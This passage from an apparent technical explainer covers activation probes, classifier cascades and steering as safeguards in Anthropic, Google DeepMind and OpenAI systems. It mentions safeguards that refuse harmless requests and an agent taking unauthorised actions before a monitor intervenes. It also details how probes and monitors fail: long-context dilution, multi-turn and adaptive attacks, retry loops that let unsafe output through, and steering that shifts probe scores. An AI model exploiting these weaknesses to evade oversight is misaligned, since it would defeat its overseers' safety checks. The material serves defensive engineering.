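Most of their paper uses a probe directly. Before the model writes anything, the probe reads one layer's activations at the last token of the prompt and determines whether the system should answer, refuse or report a conflict. It was right in 69–91% of cases, depending on the model. For Qwen3-4B Instruct, the probe wrongly selected "answer" in 8% of the cases that called for a refusal or a conflict report, compared with an average of 28% for four prompting methods. The advantage was smaller for gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model, where the best prompt matched the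 probe's overall accuracy of 82%.

Two classifiers that read only the text scored 36–37%, barely above chance, so vocabulary is a less likely explanation here than in the triage study. The probe could instead be detecting repetition, because each conflicting set contains two nearly identical documents that differ only in the answer. Adding sets with two similar documents that agree would show whether the probe detects disagreement.

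The probe can also abstain when its confidence is low. Using it only on the half of cases where its confidence was highest reduced wrongly chosen answers to 1.3%, averaged over 12 models. The probe was less reliable on sets with more documents than those it was trained on. For Llama 3.2 3B, a probe trained on sets of five documents was right 84% of the time on new sets of five but only 68% on sets of 20.

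## Using selection and steering alongside external safeguards

The triage probe could raise an alert without changing the model's answer. AI companies now use probes in a similar way to catch dangerous requests and replies. Because a probe takes almost no compute to run, it can check every conversation and pass the suspicious ones to a slower classifier that processes the text. A developer who adds selection or steering to such a system has to decide the order of the checks. Steering also requires new safety tests, because it can change how readily the model refuses harmful requests and how accurate the probe is.

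### Screening all traffic with a probe

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system with two text classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the model's reply. A reply can look harmless when read without the request, so the company later replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads both. According to Anthropic, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but took 50% more compute.

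In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced compute with a cascade, in which a small classifier screens everything and a large one runs only on what the small one passes on. They started with a small text classifier that used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. This cascade uses about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times the compute of running the large classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounts for over three-quarters of that.

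The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects. By the team's estimate, a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The cost of screening therefore practically disappears. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the cascade costs about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier version. The full results were:

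| System | Relative compute | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small and large text classifiers | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate for the last system comes from a month of real traffic in which the system recorded its decisions without acting on them. Out of a million queries, the probe would send about 55,000 to the next stage of the cascade, and the system would refuse about 500. Only the probe would check the other 945,000, so later stages could not catch any harmful exchange it missed.

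The evidence for the saving in compute is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in robustness. In about 198,000 attempts on the final system, testers found one serious jailbreak, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the test questions changed. The results are consistent with an improvement, but they mainly show that replacing a text classifier with a probe did not make the system noticeably weaker.

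### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

A probe that monitors a reply in progress must score every token, but its training labels cover whole exchanges. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 0.5 probability of harm throughout that paragraph.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to avoid this. They average the probe's logits over the last 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger it. They also weight the loss at each position t by the averaged logit z there:

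weight = e^(zₜ/τ) / (sum of e^(z/τ) over all positions)

The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and the team used τ = 1. Suppose the averaged logits at three positions are −3, −2 and 4. The last position gets 99.7% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is only 0.03, compared with 1.73 for a plain average, so the low scores at the first two positions add almost no penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 4.0, compared with 1.4, so training strongly discourages false peaks. This weighting suits a system in which one high score can interrupt the reply.

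Both changes lowered the attack success rate on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges, and combining them worked best. Reading all layers also helped, lowering the rate to about 1.4%. The probe's one clear weakness compared with the text classifiers was that it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

### Long inputs and unfamiliar conversations

Google DeepMind built its probes for a different position in the sequence. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, check the user's input to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on longer ones, including prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, most of it ordinary code. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier:

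| Error | Linear probe, average over tokens | Attention probe | Rolling-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
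| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The linear probe misses nearly every long attack because it averages over all tokens. Suppose each of 90 harmful tokens scores 10 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 8.9, but in a prompt of 900,000 it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, but its weights must sum to 1 over the whole prompt, so a very long context can also dilute the harmful part.

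Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If a stretch of ten harmless tokens has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring too high, a prompt of 100 tokens will almost never cause a false alarm, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens has 90,000 such stretches and a 59% chance of at least one false alarm. One of the probes that used maximum scores raised false alarms on 82% of the long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the rolling-window probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages.

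Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked. The probe missed 1.3% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but training took 22 times the resources. Attacks spread over several turns remained hard for every probe in the table to detect. The paper's summary score can obscure this, because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack and so gives the rolling-window probe an error of 2.6%. Users can also deliberately evade probes, and the new designs did not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

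Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with Gemini in a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends everything in between to Gemini. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled about 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide. Sending more cases to Gemini eventually increased the error, because Gemini misclassifies some prompts that the probe gets right. Google has since put probes informed by this work into the public versions of Gemini.

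### Pausing a reply for a second check

OpenAI added probes, which it calls activation classifiers, in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how they work for Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in that family. If the hidden states suggest that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system stops showing new text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then blocks the reply or lets it continue. Because a false trigger briefly delays the reply instead of blocking it, the developer can set the probe to be more sensitive.

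OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company still uses this design. OpenAI trains and tunes the probes separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

Stricter settings in Astra's broader set of safeguards also block more harmless requests. In tests by SecureBio, a biological-risk organisation, the protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. These figures include both the model's own refusals and the external checks, so they don't measure the probes separately. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that the extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

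### When two checks miss the same cases

A second check helps most if it catches what the first misses. Suppose a probe misses 10% of harmful outputs and a text classifier misses 20%, and either can block an output on its own. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. If the classifier misses everything that the probe misses, the combined miss rate is still 10%, the same as with the probe alone.

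Errors usually overlap because some cases are harder for every check. For example, if half of the harmful outputs are plain and half are disguised, the probe might miss 1% of the plain ones and 19% of the disguised ones, while the text classifier misses 2% and 38%. The average miss rates are still 10% and 20%. Even if the errors are independent within each half, both checks miss 3.6% of the harmful outputs, almost twice the 2% found by multiplying the averages.

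A cascade follows different arithmetic, because the text classifier sees only what the probe passes on and then has to confirm that it is harmful. A miss by either one lets the output through:

| | Independent errors | Errors that overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Either check can block | 2% missed | 10% missed |
| Probe must pass it on and classifier must confirm | 28% missed | 20% missed |

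In return, the cascade produces far fewer false alarms. If the probe flags 5% of harmless outputs, the classifier flags 1%, and their errors are independent, the cascade will block 0.05% of harmless outputs, compared with about 6% for a system in which either can block. A developer can then lower the probe's threshold until it misses very few harmful outputs. If the probe misses only 1% of them, the cascade misses 20.8%, barely more than the text classifier alone.

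Cunningham and colleagues improve on this by letting the probe influence the final decision as well:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe's logit is 4 and the classifier's is −2, the final score is 1.3. With a cut-off at 0, the system would block this exchange, even though the classifier alone would have allowed it. Combining the two helps because they rank attacks differently. On the fixed set of attacks, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the text classifier's was lower than that between the scores of two text classifiers. The combination of probe and classifier did best. The researchers chose the weights for those comparisons on the test set, which probably makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

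OpenAI's published detection rates suggest how far real errors can be from independent. The GPT-5.6 card gives the share of high-risk examples that its monitoring system catches in the prompt, in the model's output and overall. The overall rate is higher than either of the others, so it presumably counts a conversation as caught if the system flags either part. On that reading, the miss rates are:

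| | Prompt | Output | Both, if independent | Both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

In cybersecurity, when the system misses the output, it nearly always misses the prompt too, so checking both raises the detection rate by less than one percentage point. This is unsurprising, since the same system reads both and the test cases are deliberately difficult. In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that these safeguards are less likely to make the same errors. A developer can't assume that this has worked, and should measure how often the checks fail together instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

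### The order of checks

A system that also uses selection or steering could work in this order:

1. Check the request, so that the system doesn't generate eight samples for something it will refuse.
2. Generate the samples, with or without steering, and use a probe to abandon any that become harmful.
3. Select the sample with the best score for quality.
4. Check the selected output with a text classifier, a test suite or a human reviewer before the user sees it.

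Best-of-N can't show the user anything until it has finished and compared the samples. The user waits longer, but the final check can read the complete output before the user sees it. A system that displays text immediately may show part of a harmful reply before a check interrupts it.

The developer also has to decide what happens if the selected output fails the final check. Trying the next-best samples in turn until one passes is sensible for an ordinary quality test, but it can be dangerous for a safety check, because each retry is another chance for an unsafe output to pass by mistake.

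Suppose someone makes a harmful request, all eight samples are harmful, and the text classifier misses 20% of harmful outputs. If its errors are independent, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Chance that a harmful output gets through |
|---|---|
| Check only the selected sample and stop if it fails | 20% |
| Keep trying until one sample passes | 83% |
| Check all eight and stop if more than half fail | 5.6% |

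The last rule uses the failed samples as evidence about the request. It also protects harmless requests from occasional false alarms, since five or more of eight harmless samples would rarely fail by chance. But it requires eight checks instead of one, and its advantage disappears if the samples are so similar that the classifier misses either all of them or none, in which case every rule lets through 20%.

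The selector and the final check should also use different scores. If a probe misses 10% of harmful outputs and all eight samples are harmful, it has a 57% chance of missing at least one, assuming the misses are independent. A system that returns the sample the probe scores as safest would then return one of the missed samples, and checking it again with the same probe would only repeat the score.

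When no candidate passes, the system needs a fallback other than relaxing the check. It might return a fixed refusal or ask a person to review the case. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, which may still help with a harmless request but could contribute less to a serious attack. A coding system can report that every program failed and show which tests failed, which is more useful than presenting the best failing program as a solution.

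Some of an agent's outputs are actions, so the timing of a check matters. Astra has a separate monitor that looks for actions the user did not authorise. It reads the model's written reasoning and actions while the agent continues to work, and can pause or end the conversation. In some products the user can then review what happened and decide whether to resume. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. A check on a deletion or payment therefore has to finish before the action runs, even if that makes the agent slower.

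### Why steering calls for new safety tests

Developers usually steer models that have already been tested for safety. Those tests cover only the original model, and steering toward one behaviour can change others. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured these side effects for five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered the models to suppress refusals, reduce hallucinations or reduce bias, then used 18 datasets to test other behaviours, such as sycophancy, moral judgment and political opinions.

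They summarise the side effects in a measure called entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all other tests)

If steering changes four other scores by +10, −10, 0 and 0 percentage points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 7.1. Squaring the changes keeps improvements from cancelling out damage. But because improvements also raise the entanglement, a high value doesn't necessarily indicate harm, and a developer still has to look at the individual scores.

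The side effects depended on the combination of model, method and target. On Llama, steering against answers that contradict a supplied text also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, more openly biased and worse at moral judgments. Hallucination steering shifted some models politically to the right, by up to 25%, and others to the left, by up to 28%. Two methods aimed at the same kind of hallucination in Llama had opposite effects on another kind. A safety test of one steered model is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a different model, or even of the same model with a different vector.

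Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average. Social behaviours such as sycophancy were affected most, with some scores falling by as much as 76%. General ability tests, like the three benchmarks Raj used to limit steering strength, could therefore miss most of these side effects.

Two precautions reduced the problem. The standard set-up rejected any steering setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Removing this filter often more than doubled entanglement. Steering only when a condition was met also helped, especially with refusals, where it was about as effective as unrestricted steering, with side effects close to those of the filtered version. But the changes in Llama's refusals and moral judgments described above occurred even with conditional steering. For bias, the condition triggered when it shouldn't have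 because the relevant questions looked too much like ordinary ones.

Siu and colleagues tested fairly small models, and we don't know how large the side effects would be in the models that companies protect with probes. But even a moderate change in refusals matters when other safeguards depend on them. If steering raises the share of harmful requests that a model answers from 5% to 20%, four times as many harmful replies reach the output check, and four times as many get past it if the check still misses the same proportion.

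The check may also become less accurate if it uses hidden states, because steering shifts the logit of a linear probe at the same layer by α(w·v), whatever the text contains. If the shift is −2, a harmful reply that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5, and a probe with a cut-off at 0 misses it. A positive shift would cause false alarms on harmless replies. Tests on the unsteered model would not reveal either kind of error.

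If the shift is constant, the developer can correct the probe by subtracting α(w·v) from its logit. But conditional steering makes the correction vary from token to token, and later layers transform the added vector in ways that are harder to predict. A more general solution is to refit the probe on the steered model, as OpenAI does for each new model. The probe could also read only the layers before steering begins, since their hidden states stay the same for a given text. This would reduce accuracy somewhat in a system like Anthropic's, where the probe worked best with all layers. A frozen, unsteered copy of the model could also process the finished text, as in Goodfire's training set-up, but the developer would then have to run a second model.

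A text classifier avoids this problem because it reads only the text. It may still encounter kinds of replies that were rare in its training data, though the N-fold limit keeps this risk smaller for selection. Activation capping shows that steering can also make a model safer, but a developer needs to test the whole system with steering on, including its refusals of harmful requests, its answers to harmless ones and the error rates of every external check. The developer needs to repeat these tests after changing the steering strength, layer or base model.
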